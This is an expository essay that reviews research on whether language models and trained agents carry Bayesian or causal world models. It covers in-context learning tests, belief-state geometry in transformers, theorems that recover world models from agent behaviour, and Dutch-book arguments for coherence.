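A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Many have proposed that this is approximately Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the proposal on data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian who has seen n flips, and assumes that their order doesn't matter, must give the same prediction for the next flip as for any later one:

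p(flip n + 1 is heads | first n flips) = p(flip n + k is heads | first n flips).

Under the martingale property, imagining the coin flips between now and a later flip should, on average, leave an agent's prediction for the later flip unchanged, because imagined flips are not evidence. Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that is halfway through a drug trial and uses a language model to simulate the remaining patients, to help it decide whether to stop early. If the model violates the property, its estimate of the drug's effect can drift as it generates more patients.

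In one study, several language models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, continued series of coin flips, series of numbers from a normal distribution, and short descriptions of patients. Given 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian for the next 25, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures from that range were more common when the models continued for 100 flips. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior even in shorter runs. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the Bayesian predictions about patients.

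Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact inference by an agent that treats order as irrelevant, but they are weaker evidence against approximate inference, because small errors accumulate. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps will make at least one in 22% of runs of 25 steps and in 63% of runs of 100, which is partly why the researchers concentrated on short runs. A Bayesian who thinks a coin's bias might change over time also need not satisfy the martingale property they tested, and order nearly always matters in the text that language models learn from.

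Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the violations are real but argue that they often make predictions only slightly worse. They measure how far a model's average log loss exceeds an exact Bayesian's. If the Bayesian's own model generates the data, this excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. After 256 binary symbols, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B, whose probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. It was 0.011 bits for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, but two models are too few to tell whether coherence generally rises with size.

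After 256 symbols, predicting from the observed frequencies alone also gives nearly the Bayesian answer. The two methods differ more when there is little data. After a single head, the observed frequency of tails is zero, but a Bayesian still gives tails some probability. Chlon and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially after few examples. The excess was larger on harder tasks. When the models had to infer how two quantities determine a third, it was still 0.318 bits after 100 examples.

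A model can therefore predict nearly as well as a Bayesian even if its credences are incoherent. An excess of 0.02 bits hardly matters to someone who wants only the next symbol. It could matter more in the drug trial, because each imaginary patient becomes part of the data for predicting the next one.

### A posterior inside the network

We can't tell from matching outputs whether a network represents the two coins or has learned the figure 0.68. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for posteriors inside transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple Bayesian network, a chain of hidden states that each have an arrow to the symbol produced at that step. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can keep updating a posterior over the current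 hidden state. Shai and colleagues call this posterior a belief state.

In one of their examples, a process outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states: "zero next", "one next" and "random next". An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each state a credence of 1/3.

1. The observer multiplies each credence by the probability of a 1 in that state. This gives 0 for "zero next", 1/3 for "one next" and 1/6 for "random next".
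2. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0, 2/3 and 1/3.
3. The process has now moved on by one step. "One next" has become "random next", and "random next" has become "zero next". The new credences are 2/3 for "random next" and 1/3 for "zero next".
4. If the second digit is also a 1, it can't have come from "zero next". It must have been the random digit, so the observer becomes certain that a 0 comes next.

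| Digits so far | Zero next | One next | Random next | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The observer makes the same prediction about the next digit after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but its beliefs differ because only the second sequence establishes that the digit after next will be a 0. If a network distinguishes these cases internally, it keeps more information than it needs to predict the next digit.

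Shai and colleagues found that transformers distinguish between belief states even when those states predict the same next symbol. They trained one transformer on a process with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the correct credences about the hidden states, and plotting the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input. In another process, many of the 36 possible belief states predict the same next symbol. Distances between the transformer's internal states correlated strongly with distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and much less with distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

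Text depends on many hidden variables, and a joint posterior over all of them would be enormous. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a single stream of symbols that combined five small processes. Nothing in the data indicated that there were five. A joint posterior over their hidden states would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate posteriors need only 10. After training, the transformer used about 10, which was enough for perfect predictions as long as the hidden states stayed independent given the symbols. When the researchers made them dependent, transformers still learned separate posteriors first and added dimensions later in training.

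Separate posteriors save space for the same reason that a Bayesian network does, but they have no equivalent of its arrows. After the burglar alarm rings, they would include a credence in a robbery and another in a fault, but not the link between the two. If the engineer then found no fault, the credence in a robbery would not change.

### Belief states in language models

These transformers were trained on artificial sequences, and the evidence from language models is less clear. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions were close to the true distribution, and its internal states lay along a curve that tracked the mean. When the mean suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's predictions soon centred on the new mean but became more spread out, and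 took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

Sarfati and colleagues also altered the internal states directly. Moving them along the curve shifted the predicted mean and largely preserved the spread, while moving them in a straight line towards the far end of the curve made the predictions much too spread out. These interventions show that the states influence the model's output, which a readout alone cannot establish. However, predicting numbers drawn from one distribution is almost as closed a task as the wind-tunnel tasks.

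*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its internal state in one of eight directions. About every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text. A linear readout from this transformer accounted for 49% of the variation in the exact posterior over directions. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

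Much of this could come from recognizing the eight directions without knowing how they follow one another. Another transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 41% on the same documents, 8 points less than the first. This difference is the best evidence that the first transformer used its knowledge of the ring to update. The difference disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of direction, where that knowledge doesn't help.

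In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model in which nobody had planted any. Levinson found 13 groups of internal features that might each represent a mixture of three or four alternatives. In five groups, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature did, but this happened in none of the three randomly assembled comparison groups. Only one of the five, which seemed to distinguish first-, second- and third-person text, had a clear enough meaning for Levinson to test by intervention. Interventions on it had the intended effect 42% of the time, but the comparison groups scored up to 36%. Its mixture also gave no advantage in intermediate cases, where a belief state should be most useful.

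Levinson calls these findings preliminary. All 13 groups seem to concern grammar or style, such as how formal a passage is. Even if they are belief states, the beliefs are about the kind of text the model is reading.

### Judgments on small causal graphs

Researchers can also ask a language model about causes in words. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four models the questions that Rehder and Waldmann had put to 48 students in 2017. The graph has two causes of one effect, as in the burglar alarm example. One prompt said that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility, and asked how likely one of these was, given facts about the others.

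GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly rated one cause as more likely when the other was present. They also violated the Markov condition more than the students did, treating one cause as evidence for the other when nothing was known about the effect.

Later tests included more models, and most of them followed the network better than people do. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found that 27 of 30 models explained away, and eight violated the Markov condition when they answered without reasoning first. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) reports similar results for more than 20 models. Dettki, Wu and Rehder also replaced the variable names with random strings and added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers stayed nearly the same. Some smaller models were less consistent,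 but step-by-step reasoning often helped.

Stronger explaining away doesn't necessarily make the models' answers better. The prompts give no probabilities, so there are no uniquely correct answers to compare them with. Dettki, Wu and Rehder instead fitted each model's answers with a version of the noisy OR,

p(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2.

C1 and C2 are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m1 and m2 are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. The best-fitting values of m1 and m2 were larger for most language models than for people, and the best-fitting b was smaller.

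As in the retirement experiment, unmentioned causes reduce how much explaining away is correct. Suppose each cause has a prior of 0.5 and the effect has occurred. If the causes always work and nothing else produces the effect, the probability of the first cause is 100% when the second is absent and 50% when it is present. If each cause works with probability 0.6 and unmentioned causes produce the effect with probability b = 0.3, the figures are 71% and 55%. The students' answers for the two cases differed by about 10 points. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts didn't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, which could explain part of the difference between people and models.

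The fitted networks also predicted answers left out of the fitting, and for several language models they did so at least as well as for people. This supports the as-if claim for this one graph. The experimenters supplied the graph, though, as in most of the experiments with people, so the answers show how a model reasons about a network described to it, but not whether it organizes its own medical or economic knowledge that way.

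### From small posteriors to one network of beliefs

A closed task has one or a few hidden variables, and the training data fix the prior. A Bayesian network of beliefs about the world would have to use the same variables for many different questions. A language model that can track five hidden states exactly might still assign different probabilities to the same medical claim when it answers a patient and when it completes a research abstract.

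It is also unclear what a text predictor's beliefs are about. If a letter's first lines suggest that the writer believes the Earth is flat, a good predictor should expect the rest of the letter to say so. This posterior is about the writer, and the predictor could have it regardless of what information it contains about the shape of the Earth. Most experiments on belief states avoid this difficulty because the only thing to know about is the hidden process that produces the symbols.

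Different readouts of the same model can also disagree. When Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the "a to b, b to a" task, its next-token probabilities favoured the correct answer 21.4% of the time. When they asked it to think step by step, only 9% of its final answers were correct, which is close to guessing. They used a single prompt and small samples, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But if such differences are common, researchers who describe what a model believes have to specify which readout they used.

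Coppola's theorem that transformers are Bayesian networks holds whatever a model has learned, so it can't show whether a particular model's beliefs are structured like one. Better evidence would come from changing a model's internal representation of a variable it learned about from ordinary text. Suppose researchers find an internal state in a language model that seems to represent a patient's infection. Strengthening that state should raise the probability the model assigns to a fever. It should not affect the probability of a drug reaction until the text mentions a rash, which either an infection or a drug reaction could cause. The same state should have these effects when the model makes a diagnosis, fills in a chart or continues a story about a hospital. The method used to find the state should find no such state in a network with random weights.

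If the model passed the test for one variable, that would establish only a fragment of a Bayesian network, so the researchers would have to repeat the test for many related variables. They might instead find that the model has several states for infection, each used in a different kind of text, and that changing one does not change the others. That would be evidence against a single network of beliefs, even if each state matched an exact posterior in its own setting.

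## What an agent's competent behaviour reveals about its model of the world

Researchers can look for a variable inside a model only if they have access to its internal states. An agent's choices are much easier to observe, and people often infer beliefs from choices. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains tomorrow than £10 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely than not. Several theorems make such inferences precise, and those that assume more competence let researchers infer more.

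### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem about agents with consistent preferences. In his framework, an act is anything that assigns a consequence to every way the world might be. Taking an umbrella, for instance, keeps a walker dry if it rains and gives them something unnecessary to carry if it is sunny. Savage's axioms require that the agent can compare any two acts and that its preferences don't run in a circle. The agent must also ignore any circumstances in which two acts have the same consequence, so if both lead to the same consequence in dry weather, only what happens in the rain should affect the choice between them.

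An agent that satisfies these axioms and a few more technical ones chooses as if it had credences p and utilities u, and ranked each act f by its expected utility,

Σ p(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all possible states of the world s. Only one set of credences fits its preferences, and only one set of utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

These credences can satisfy every axiom and still be wildly wrong, like those of a gambler who is certain that a fair coin will land heads. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that we may be able to assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that acts at random, although acting at random takes no knowledge of the world.

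The credences also aren't unique, because they depend on which outcomes count as equally good in every state, as *State-Dependent Utilities* explains. Suppose a farmer doesn't mind whether he wins £100 if it rains or £100 if it stays dry. Two descriptions fit all his bets. Either money is worth the same to him in both cases and his credence in rain is 1/2, or he needs money twice as much in dry weather and his credence in rain is 2/3, because 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2.

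The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that the derived credences and utilities may not be what the agent really believes and wants, and that another kind of formula might describe its psychology better. But they suggest that real beliefs and desires are the best explanation of such orderly preferences. This is the realist's argument for Bayesian psychology again. Even if this argument succeeds, we need a further assumption about how well the agent does to conclude that its beliefs are true.

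### Success across many interventions

A thermostat keeps a room warm without any model of heating. Levine imagines connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat increases the output, which makes the room colder. An agent that kept succeeding however someone rewired its surroundings would need to track what affects what.

Richens and Everitt proved a theorem along these lines in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a score, called its utility. Its regret is how far its policy's expected score falls below that of the best possible policy. Researchers intervene on the environment by fixing a variable or transforming its value, for instance by switching yes to no. They can also mix interventions, applying one with some probability and another otherwise. They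 tell the agent which intervention they have made but give it no chance to practise.

Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. In a numerical version of this example, an AI prescribes one of two drugs for an infection. The standard drug cures only the ordinary strain, the new drug cures only the resistant strain, and the AI scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. The AI can't see which strain a patient has, but the resistant strain is more common among patients who have recently been in hospital. The researchers want to recover p, the probability that a recently hospitalised patient has the resistant strain.

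1. In a simulation, they send each patient to hospital with probability q, and otherwise infect the patient directly with the ordinary strain. They tell the AI the value of q.
2. The new drug then cures a patient with probability qp, and the standard drug with probability 1 − qp.
3. When q is small, the standard drug is better. As the researchers raise q, the two drugs become equally good at qp = 1/2, and beyond that point the AI should prescribe the new one.
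4. If the AI switches at q = 0.625, then p = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

In a similar series of questions about patients kept out of hospital, this time mixed with patients given the resistant strain, the AI might switch prescriptions at 0.556. This implies that patients kept out of hospital have a 0.1 probability of having the resistant strain. Since sending someone to hospital raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.8, there must be an arrow from hospital stays to the strain. The researchers can then leave hospital stays alone and recover the overall probability of the resistant strain. If it is 0.24, then 20% of patients have been in hospital, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The researchers can therefore work out this percentage from the AI's prescriptions, even though its score doesn't depend directly on hospital stays.

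The limit on regret ensures that these numbers are accurate, not just opinions that could be mistaken. Suppose p is really 0.8 but the AI acts as if it were 0.6, so it switches at q = 0.833. Just below that point, it prescribes the standard drug and cures a third of its patients, when the new drug would cure two thirds, so its regret is 1/3. An AI whose regret never exceeds 0.05 must switch at a point that implies a value of p between 0.76 and 0.84, and halving this limit roughly halves the range.

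Richens and Everitt proved that the same method works for almost all environments that meet their assumptions. If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of interventions, its behaviour determines the whole causal Bayesian network over the variables that influence its utility, including variables the agent never observes. If its regret is small but not zero, the recovered probabilities have errors roughly proportional to the regret, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows. Conversely, they proved that anyone with an approximately correct causal network can find a policy with low regret.

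### What the theorem assumes

The researchers must know the agent's utility. If the AI secretly values a cure by the new drug twice as much as a cure by the standard one, a switch at 0.625 implies that p is 0.53, not 0.8. The farmer example has the same problem. Levine notes that without further assumptions nobody can recover both an agent's goals and its model from behaviour alone, because many combinations of goals and model produce the same behaviour.

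The agent must also do well under a huge range of interventions, covering every environment variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to reveal part of the network, but their theorem doesn't cover this case. The theorem also assumes that researchers can ask the agent unlimited questions and learn its exact policy each time. Levine lists as an open problem how many questions are enough when each one produces a single action.

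A third assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that its score depends on. This holds for a classifier that labels scans but not for a robot that moves objects. Richens and Everitt thought the assumption served mainly to simplify the proofs. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends the theorem to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

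The words "almost all" exclude environments in which a variable happens to make no difference to the best decision. For example, a variable might change how widely the outcome varies but not its average, and choices made to maximize the average could not reveal it.

These conditions are demanding, and perhaps no agent could meet them. Passive observation can't generally establish which way an arrow points, so an agent trained only on passive data would need extra assumptions to cope with every intervention. Computation is another obstacle. Suppose an agent learns that the guest list in the dinner-party network obeys every rule, and the agent must bet on whether Ann is coming. To have zero regret in every such network, it would have to solve the host's logic puzzles. A small average regret is easier to achieve because it allows mistakes in rare situations, but the agent's behaviour then reveals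 less about its model of those situations.

Even so, the theorem is much more informative than an older result often cited for the same idea. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which people often summarize as the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only that, under strong assumptions, such a controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, a condition met even by a controller that does the same thing in every state.

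### Success at long sequences of goals

Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to a charging point, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

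Suppose researchers want to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. They offer the robot a choice of two goals. In both, it pushes the door 100 times, returning to its starting point after each push. One goal is for the door to open at most r times, and the other is for it to open more than r times. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, the best robot chooses "more than r" for every r up to 69 and "at most r" from 70 onwards. The value of r at which it switches therefore reveals the probability to within about one percentage point.

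A much worse robot reveals nearly as much. If δ is 0.5, the robot may pick the less likely goal, but only when that goal is at least half as likely as the other. This is the case only for r from 68 to 71, a range of four pushes in 100. With 10,000 pushes, the range is about 40 pushes, or 0.4 percentage points. The general bound on the error in a transition probability p is

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

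so it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the goal length. For agents that are close to optimal, the error shrinks faster. An agent that often fails can therefore still determine an accurate model, provided it keeps beating the required rate on very long goals.

This guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose an action causes an accident with probability 0.001, n is 1,000 and δ is 0.5. The error bound is then 0.002, twice the accident's probability, so it doesn't rule out an agent that acts as if the accident were impossible. A generally competent agent could still have a poor model of the accidents that matter most for safety.

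Richens and colleagues also proved that no world model can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step. A robot that must open a door with its next action needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Choices between long sequences reveal how large the probabilities are, as well as their order. Theorems like Savage's usually concern single choices, which is one reason they don't show that an agent knows how its environment works.

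Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as one over the square root of the longest goal length that the agents handled well on average. This is encouraging for using the method on imperfect agents, though real environments have far more than 20 states.

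The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never randomizes its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and proves the result for somewhat less general agents too. An agent that randomizes its actions therefore still needs knowledge of its environment.

An agent's ability to pursue new goals reveals less about its causal knowledge than its ability to cope with new environments. Suppose rain wets a pavement within a single time step. An agent can pursue any goal involving the two if it knows how likely each combination of rain and wetness is to follow each of its actions. Unless someone might intervene, for instance by covering the pavement, it doesn't need to know that the rain causes the wetness. Under the 2025 theorem, the agent's behaviour therefore reveals the transition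 probabilities, but not necessarily the causal arrows between variables that change within the same time step.

Richens and colleagues also describe a version of their result for agents whose beliefs may be false. It assumes that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than that it succeeds in the real environment. That model can then be recovered by asking the same questions. This version requires less than Savage's axioms do because it uses only the action the agent takes, not a ranking of all the alternatives.

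### What an agent has to remember

A doctor who moves to a new hospital may have to discover for herself that resistant strains are common there. Yamin and colleagues study agents that, like this doctor, must work out which environment they are in using only the results of their own actions.

Their main theorem concerns two environments that look identical at some point but require different actions there. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually reach that point in a different memory state in each. If it takes the right action 95% of the time in each environment, an observer who knew its policy and could read its memory could work out which action it was about to take, and so identify the environment 95% of the time.

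Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small maze where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent has to reach either the upper or the lower exit, and in one of the two environments the controls for up and down are swapped. They trained several neural networks and tried to tell from each network's internal state whether the controls were swapped.

| Network | Reached the correct exit | Controls identified on first arrival at the fork | Controls identified on later visits |
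|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 78% | 48% | 100% |

When a network first reached the fork, it had no information about how the controls worked, because nothing in the corridor depended on them. After trying one branch and coming back, the networks with memory almost always distinguished the two cases. The network without memory did worse than guessing because it often failed to leave the fork before time ran out. A similar network that received information about the controls succeeded every time.

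The experiment shows that these networks stored one useful fact, which is far less than a model of the maze. A posterior over the two environments would explain the results, but so would a record that "up" had moved the agent down.

Yamin and colleagues' other theorem shows that more can be recovered from an agent's memory. If that memory is enough to predict the agent's success at a rich set of test goals, a decoder can use it to recover approximately what each action will do next. The theorem assumes much of its conclusion, because Yamin and colleagues choose test goals whose values are themselves predictions about the next state. In the maze, better performance on the task didn't guarantee a more readable model. A decoder trained on the memory of the recurrent network that saw only positions mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing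 the most common one. For the network that saw the last three steps, which reached the exit more often, the error fell only from 47% to 33%.

### Two models that fit the same behaviour

The theorems about interventions and goals assume that researchers can question an agent about every relevant situation. In practice, researchers may see an AI only in its usual surroundings and have to predict what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much can be predicted in this way. They define an AI's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model, such as "this treatment will work with probability 0.8". The model is a mathematical representation that describes the AI's behaviour, and they make no claim about how the AI works inside.

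In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, say a tablet and an injection. The AI is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the results of both treatments in its usual environment, including how those results correlate with blood pressure. Some new patients are taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. The question is which treatment the AI will choose for them.

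Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the researchers can see a patient's type. The table shows what cures each type, first in the usual environment and then under two models of what happens when everyone takes the second drug.

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Cured by, usually | With second drug, Model A | With second drug, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
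| 1 | Normal | Injection only | Injection only | Injection only |
| 2 | Abnormal | Injection only | Neither | Tablet only |
| 3 | Abnormal | Tablet only | Injection only | Tablet only |
| 4 | Normal | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Abnormal | Neither | Injection only | Tablet only |

In the usual environment, the injection cures 60% of patients and the tablet cures 40%. Both models predict this, and they assign the same probability to every combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome. An AI with either model prescribes the injection. With the second drug, Model A predicts that the injection will cure 80% and the tablet 20%, so the AI keeps prescribing the injection. Model B predicts 40% for the injection and 80% for the tablet, so the AI switches to the tablet. If Model A is correct, an AI with Model B chooses the better treatment every time until the second drug is introduced, and then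 cures 20% of its patients when it could have cured 80%.

The models are the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already normal. Among these patients, the injection cures an extra 20% of the whole population. The usual data don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed, so a grounded AI could believe anything about their response. Its estimate of the injection's overall advantage could lie anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This range includes negative and positive numbers, so the researchers can't rule out either choice.

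A smaller change would make the AI predictable. If the second drug altered the blood pressure of only 10% of patients, and the rest still contributed 0.2 to the injection's advantage, the total advantage would be at least 0.1 under every model that fits the data. The AI would then have to prescribe the injection. Bellot and colleagues derive a general condition for exactly when observers can rule out a decision after a known intervention. If observers know only that some variable's mechanism will change, but not how, they can't rule out any decision.

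The range widens if the AI's goal differs from the one the researchers measure. Suppose that a patient the researchers count as cured has at least a 90% probability of also being cured by the AI's standard. The injection's advantage, in the AI's view, could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. With no information about how the two goals are related, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

Beliefs about what would have happened to the same patient under different circumstances are even harder to infer. In the usual environment, the injection cures every patient with normal blood pressure, so it harms none of them. Among patients with abnormal blood pressure, a third recover with the tablet and two thirds fail to recover with the injection, but the data don't show whether any of those who fail with the injection would have recovered with the tablet. The AI might therefore believe that the injection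 harms nobody, or that it harms 20% of all patients. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour can never establish that an AI believes its decisions are unfair, if fairness means that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires the agent to do well after the second drug arrives too. A single question about those patients would distinguish Model A from Model B. Bellot and colleagues show that grounding in additional environments narrows the range of possible choices. A good record is therefore strong evidence about an agent's model only for the kinds of change the record includes.

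### A recoverable model and a stored one

Richens and Everitt show that an agent's policy across all interventions determines a causal network, which an observer can calculate from the policy. In the same way, anyone with a table of the distances between towns can draw a map of them, up to rotation and reflection, even though the table contains no drawing. As Levine notes, the theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents this network, or whether it represents it at all.

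If the doctor's memorized list gave the best treatment for every patient in every possible ward, after every possible intervention, researchers could recover the correct causal network by questioning her. She still would not literally be reasoning with a network, because changing one entry in her list would change only one prescription.

No real doctor could memorize such a list, because the number of interventions grows exponentially with the number of variables. A capable agent must compute most of its answers from something much smaller. This is a good reason to expect it to reuse information about how its environment works, which could take the form of, for example, a graph, a simulation or a collection of procedures that each cover part of the environment. Richens and colleagues likewise caution that their theorem establishes that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent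 uses one to plan.

The recovered network also depends on the researchers' choice of variables. The proof assumes they know which variables the environment contains and which affect the score. If they describe patients by strain and hospital stay, they recover a network of strains and hospital stays, even if the AI sorts patients in some other way that leads to the same prescriptions.

To learn what is inside the agent, researchers have to alter its internal states. Richens and Everitt cite a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal states encoded the position on the board, and when the researchers changed the encoded position, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. Behaviour alone can't supply this kind of evidence, although a representation of the current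 board is not yet a model of how moves change it. Internal methods can also find knowledge that isn't evident from behaviour. An agent with an accurate model may plan so badly that its choices violate the theorems' assumptions, and Richens and colleagues accept that examining its internal states might then reveal the model when questioning the agent does not.

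## Whether greater capability makes an agent's beliefs more coherent

An agent can know enough to succeed at a task and still have credences that contradict one another. Many AI safety researchers expect such contradictions to become harder to find as agents become more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives a three-premise argument for this in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the reference website Arbital. In this argument, an agent is coherent if its credences obey the rules of probability and its choices maximize expected utility.

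1. An incoherent agent will sometimes behave in a way that leaves it worse off than some available alternative would, whatever happens. Decision theorists call such behaviour dominated.
2. A process strong and general enough to produce a very capable agent will tend to remove dominated behaviour wherever a better alternative is cheap to compute. The process could be training, redesign by programmers or the agent's own changes to itself.
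3. If people can predict that an agent will make a particular mistake of this kind, the mistake is also cheap for the agent to find.
4. People should therefore not expect to predict any specific incoherence in a sufficiently optimized agent.

The conclusion allows the agent to be incoherent in ways that people can't foresee.

### Dutch books and money pumps

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will stay dry. The agent should be willing to pay 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p for a bet that pays £1 if it doesn't. Together these form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, because the agent pays £1.10 for both and gets back exactly £1 whether or not it rains.

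An agent that responds to evidence in the wrong way can also be exploited. In the thermometer example, a doctor has a credence of 0.2 that the reading will be high and a credence of 0.37 in an infection given a high reading. Suppose that after a high reading she would raise her credence in an infection only to 0.30. A bookmaker who knows this can profit in three steps.

1. Before the reading, the bookmaker charges her 37p for a bet that pays £1 if the patient is infected, and promises a refund if the reading isn't high.
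2. The bookmaker also charges her 1.4p for a bet that pays 7p if the reading is high, which is a fair price at a credence of 0.2.
3. If the reading is high, the bookmaker buys back the first bet at her new price of 30p.

After a high reading, she loses 7p on the first bet and wins 7p on the second. Otherwise, she gets her refund and the second bet pays nothing. Either way, she loses the 1.4p. The bookmaker must know in advance that she will react too weakly, because the same bets would make her money if she reacted too strongly.

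The general result for credences at a single time is a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. As the economist Isaiah Andrews explains in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), nobody can make a Dutch book against a finite set of credences if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. That distribution could still be very inaccurate. For example, an agent that was certain every share price would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow could be coherent.

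De Finetti's theorem also gives only a probability distribution, not a graph. Every coherent set of credences fits some Bayesian network, so coherence is no reason to expect an agent's beliefs to have sparse connections or causal arrows. Even if Yudkowsky's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a capable agent reasons with a Bayesian network.

A money pump exploits circular preferences, much as a Dutch book exploits incoherent credences. In Yudkowsky's example, someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, they pay $50 for each taxi ride to the city they prefer, and after three rides they are back in Berkeley and have spent $150.

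Another example uses a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences, because the second choice is a 10% chance of facing the first. Suppose a player with these preferences has a switch set to the 10% chance of $1 million. The player pays a penny to change it to the 9% chance of $5 million, and then a ten-sided die is rolled. Nine times out of ten, the player wins nothing wherever the switch is set. Otherwise, the choice becomes a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another penny to change the switch back. Either way, a player who never touched the switch would have won the same prize without paying.

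### Where the theorems stop

It is often claimed that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes this. The theorem usually cited, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility. It doesn't show that an agent that violates an axiom will lose anything.

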